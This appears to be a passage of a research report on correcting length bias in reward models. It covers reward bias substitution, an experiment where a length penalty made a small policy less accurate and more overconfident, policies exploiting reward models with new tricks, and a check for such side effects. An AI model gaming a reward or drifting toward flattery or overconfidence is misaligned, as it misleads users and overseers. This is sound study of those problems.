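These studies used different models, data and tests, so their gains don't show which method is best. Four of them compared their methods with an older one, ODIN, whose results varied widely with the setting. ODIN improved on the uncorrected reward when Zhao and colleagues and Cai and colleagues used it to train policies, but it did slightly worse in Bu and colleagues' test and failed badly in Kim and colleagues' version for a smaller model. A developer would need to try the methods on its own data, starting with those that need little compute.

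| Method | What it needs | Reported gain | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style control | Votes, with the length and markdown of each answer | A ranking at equal length and layout | Can remove credit for useful detail; doesn't correct training data |
| Fitted length curve (Zhao and colleagues) | A very small second network | Length-controlled win rate up from 68% to 73% | Accuracy down from 81% to 74% where people chose the longer answer |
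| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | About 945,000 comparisons generated by another model | Length-controlled win rate up from 19% to 37% | Accuracy on RewardBench chat down from 72% to 49% |
| Prompts with length limits (Cai and colleagues) | Length instructions added to existing prompts | Accuracy on length-balanced pairs up from 54–61% to 70–73% | More training examples; both kinds are necessary |
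| Length weight for each prompt (Bu and colleagues) | Labels in which the preferred length varies with the prompt | 37% wins and 28% losses against the uncorrected policy | Can learn labellers' biases about particular topics |
| Step-by-step judging (Soumik) | A longer response from the judge | Claude's agreement on MT-Bench up from 58% to 65% | Little gain for some judges; considerable style bias remains |
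| Attractive wrong answers (Zhou and colleagues) | Extra answers written and checked by a strong model | Overturned verdicts down from 31–33% to 9–12% for reward models | JudgeBench agreement down by 3–4 points; may teach distrust of good formatting |

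## Checking whether a correction removed the bias or moved it

Developers usually judge a length correction by whether length affects the reward less afterwards. But training on the corrected reward still favours the highest-scoring responses, and those may now score well because of a different surface cue. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

A length penalty favours "The bridge opened in 1932" over "The bridge probably opened in 1932, but I'm not certain", regardless of how likely the policy is to have the date wrong. If the reward model also scores confident answers higher, the penalty has removed one of the few things that offset that bias, which was the extra reward for longer answers.

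### Stored answers and newly trained ones

Suppose a developer checks every version of its reward model on the same 2,000 pairs of answers. An older model wrote the answers, and its confident statements are usually right, so rewarding confidence looks harmless. The developer then adds a length penalty and trains a new policy, which states almost everything confidently and is often wrong. The stored pairs contain few confident wrong answers, so the reward model's accuracy on those pairs barely reflects the problem.

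The stored pairs are sampled from the audit distribution, and the new policy's answers are sampled from the policy-induced distribution. The policy-induced distribution gives prompt x and answer y the probability D(x) × π(y|x), where D(x) is how often the prompt occurs and π(y|x) is how often the policy gives that answer to it. Training changes π, and therefore this distribution, but not the stored pairs, so results on those pairs can't show how the policy's answers have changed. Pearson's template detector had the same weakness, since its score on old responses couldn't show that coaches had changed their templates.

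### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, against a public Skywork reward model. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and the reward for each answer was

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens/100)

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, each for 600 steps with a different random seed. At λ = 8, an answer lost 8 points for every extra 100 tokens.

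They then gave each policy 1,000 trivia questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Another language model compared the answers with the correct ones. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
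| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without a penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline. The score for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones also fell, from 0.72 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure of sycophancy in the last row showed no clear change.

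The policies became more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points with no penalty to 43 points with the strongest penalty, as accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by only 4.

The proposed mechanism is less certain than the harm. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which reward models scored an answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence, which fits their explanation. But they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change in these runs. They also didn't count refusals, and more refusals would lower trivia accuracy too. Refusals may have increased, since they cite work by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a similar penalty became too ready to refuse.

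The strongest penalty may also have been too strong. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the unpenalised policies had little room to become wordy, and their answers were only 12 tokens longer than the starting model's. A λ of 4 brought answers back to roughly the starting model's length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Clear harm appeared at a λ of 8, when answers were 11 per cent shorter than before training.

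The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy at the strongest setting runs from 29 to 52 per cent. With 1,000 questions, sampling error for one policy is only about 3 points either way, so the four policies must have differed considerably in accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can damage something else, but it used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it is a poor basis for predicting the damage to a large chatbot.

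### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any irrelevant cue changed besides the one the correction targeted.

| Change in true quality | Other cues unchanged | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
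| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The run with the strongest penalty was placed in the bottom right cell because trivia accuracy fell and confidence rose. That label depends on how quality is measured, and the same run would have counted as neutral substitution if the measure had been multiple-choice accuracy.

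The name "no effect" can also mislead. In this table, a correction that makes answers a third shorter and changes nothing else belongs under "no effect" unless the quality measure gives credit for brevity, even though most readers would call it a success. A developer that wants concise answers therefore has to include concision in that measure.

A change in another cue also counts in either direction. A length correction that also reduced flattery would be called a contaminated success, or substitution if quality didn't improve. A developer should therefore check the direction of each change before worrying about the label.

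A correction may overcorrect because it is too strong or because it removes something useful, such as the detail in longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. If one of them beats the original reward, the correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed something useful.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

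Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. To prove this, they need only one example in which the test results are identical but the outcomes differ. The version below reverses one correlation in their example so that confidence rises instead of falling.

1. Measure length, confidence and correctness in standard deviations. The original reward is length + confidence + correctness, and the correction removes length. True quality is correctness alone.
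2. Take a fixed test set in which the three features are uncorrelated. Calculate any score you like from the answers, the two rewards and even the true quality.
3. Take four starting models. In their own answers, length goes with confidence and correctness in different ways.
4. Train each model on both rewards. Rewarding length also pulls in whatever goes with length in that model's answers. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of another feature by −(its correlation with length)/β.

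With β equal to 1, the results are:

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

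When training stops rewarding length, Model A improves because its longer answers tend to be less correct, while Model D gets worse because its longer answers tend to be more correct. Step 2 doesn't depend on the starting model, so the test score is the same in all four rows. It would also be the same across rows with a larger test set or an extra section on flattery.

The example assumes normal distributions, rewards that add up, and policies trained to their optimum. These assumptions don't weaken the proof, which only has to show that such cases exist, but they mean it can't show how common the cases are. In practice, a fixed test is still a reasonable way to discard bad reward models before using them to train policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on the RewardBench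 test had a rank correlation of .75 with how well the reward models worked in best-of-N selection, and .61 with how well they worked in PPO training.

If the stored answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can also weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would write. This works poorly when training leads to answers that the starting model rarely gives, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

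We can tell the outcomes apart by measuring how true quality and the other cues change in the trained policies' own answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove this too, but it is true almost by definition, since the outcome table uses those changes. The practical difficulty is measuring true quality and knowing which cues to track.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example of the gap between a reward model's test scores and how it performs in training. The researchers listed the tricks a policy had used to exploit a reward model, then retrained the reward model on pairs that contrasted a good answer with one that used a trick. The old and new reward models had similar average accuracy on the test set, but a policy could still exploit the new one, mostly with different tricks. Two runs against the same reward model might also turn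 up different tricks, so the retraining may not have caused all of the change. Even so, correcting the known exploits was not enough to prevent exploitation.

### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections. One fits a smooth curve to reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. The other is the probe from *One Bias After Another*, which removes the reward model's internal signal for length. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and the answer that each of five reward models scored highest was selected, with and without the corrections.

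On prompts from AlpacaEval, the curve reduced the usual measure of length bias, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across all answers, from .316 to .037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-N compares, the average strength rose slightly, from .103 to .116.

Both results can be true because prompts differ. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high rewards, and requests for definitions get short answers with low rewards. Reward then rises with length overall, even if length has no effect on the reward when two essays are compared. Subtracting the overall trend creates a bias toward the shorter essay.

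The table gives the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen before it, so 50 per cent means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation: original | Correlation: curve | Correlation: probe | Win rate: curve | Win rate: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | .168 | .048 | .005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
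| Allen, Llama 8B | −.061 | −.099 | −.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | .134 | −.065 | .087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | .065 | −.138 | .032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | .088 | −.228 | .041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve left four of the five reward models favouring shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, it left all five favouring longer answers, and the share of correct answers that the Allen model selected fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The probe moved every correlation in the table towards zero and raised four models' win rates, but it lowered the Allen model's win rate to 46.2 per cent.

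Most of these differences in win rate are small, and the comparison may favour the probe because three of the probe's developers also worked on this test and the researchers left the curve at its default strength. They did not measure confidence or flattery in the selected answers, so the losses could come from either overcorrection or substitution.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training and found that none had enough evidence to establish a clean success.

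- In five, the quality of the policy's answers fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 tests above.
- Twelve reported better answers after training or selection but didn't track enough other cues. These include the methods of Zhao, Cai, Kim and their respective colleagues.
- Thirteen did not measure the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers, or did not separate it from other changes.

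A few of the twelve reported length, and one also reported refusals. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, which was the cue that moved in the experiment on the small Llama model.

The survey found that the researchers' evidence would look much the same if their methods had also made the policy more confident or more flattering. This doesn't show that the corrections failed. Many of the researchers set out to show that their method made answers shorter and better, and they did.

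The classification also involves some judgment. One of the five papers adds a length penalty to direct preference optimisation. At one setting, its win rate on summaries fell from about 56 to about 45 per cent. The paper describes the difference as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither analysis accounts for variation between runs.

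### A before-and-after check

A developer can use the outcome table to test its own correction:

1. Choose at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another.
2. From each, produce one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. Use short training runs with several seeds, or best-of-N if training is too expensive. Keep the prompts, β and number of steps the same.
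3. Give the policies new prompts and measure length, confidence, flattery and correctness. For confidence, ask for the probability that an answer is right. For flattery, object to correct answers and count how often the policy abandons them.
4. Measure correctness against known answers, or with a judge that doesn't use the reward's own criteria. Otherwise the check may repeat the reward model's mistakes.
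5. Subtract the original policy's results from the corrected policy's, calculate margins of error, and find the outcome in the table.
6. If quality fell, try weaker versions of the correction.

The developer should also record the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. If the correction shrinks all the rewards, the policy will change less, as it would with a larger β, for a reason unrelated to length.

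Flattery is worth tracking because flattering answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattering answers, though flattery did not clearly increase in the training experiment.

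The numbers in the following table are invented. They show one correction applied to two starting models.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Model A: original reward | Model A: corrected | Model B: original reward | Model B: corrected | Margin of error for each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | 310 | 220 | 290 | 205 | ±15 |
| Stated confidence | 74% | 75% | 72% | 81% | ±3 points |
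| Correct answers abandoned | 22% | 21% | 25% | 26% | ±4 points |
| Questions answered correctly | 61% | 66% | 63% | 57% | ±3 points |

For model A, correctness rises by 5 points and the changes in confidence and flattery are within their margins of error, so the correction succeeded by these measures. For model B, confidence rises by 9 points and correctness falls by 6, which is harmful substitution. Both cases use the same reward model, so its accuracy on a fixed test set would be the same.

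Suppose the developer then halves the correction for model B and gets answers of 245 words, with 73 per cent confidence and 64 per cent correct. The changes in confidence and correctness from the original policy are both within their margins of error. This counts as "no effect" in the outcome table, but the answers are 45 words shorter and not measurably worse, so the developer may well prefer this version.

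Tracking more cues makes the check more thorough but produces more false alarms. With 95 per cent margins and independent errors, the chance that at least one unaffected cue appears to change is about 10 per cent for two cues and 64 per cent for twenty. A developer that tracks many cues should repeat the run before acting on a single surprising change.

The check can also miss changes that cancel out. If a policy becomes more confident about medicine and less confident about history, its average confidence may stay the same, so it helps to compare results by topic. The check also can't detect a cue nobody measured. A developer can reduce that risk by having people read a sample of answers from both policies, without knowing which is which, and describe the differences they notice. The developer can use those descriptions to decide what to measure next.
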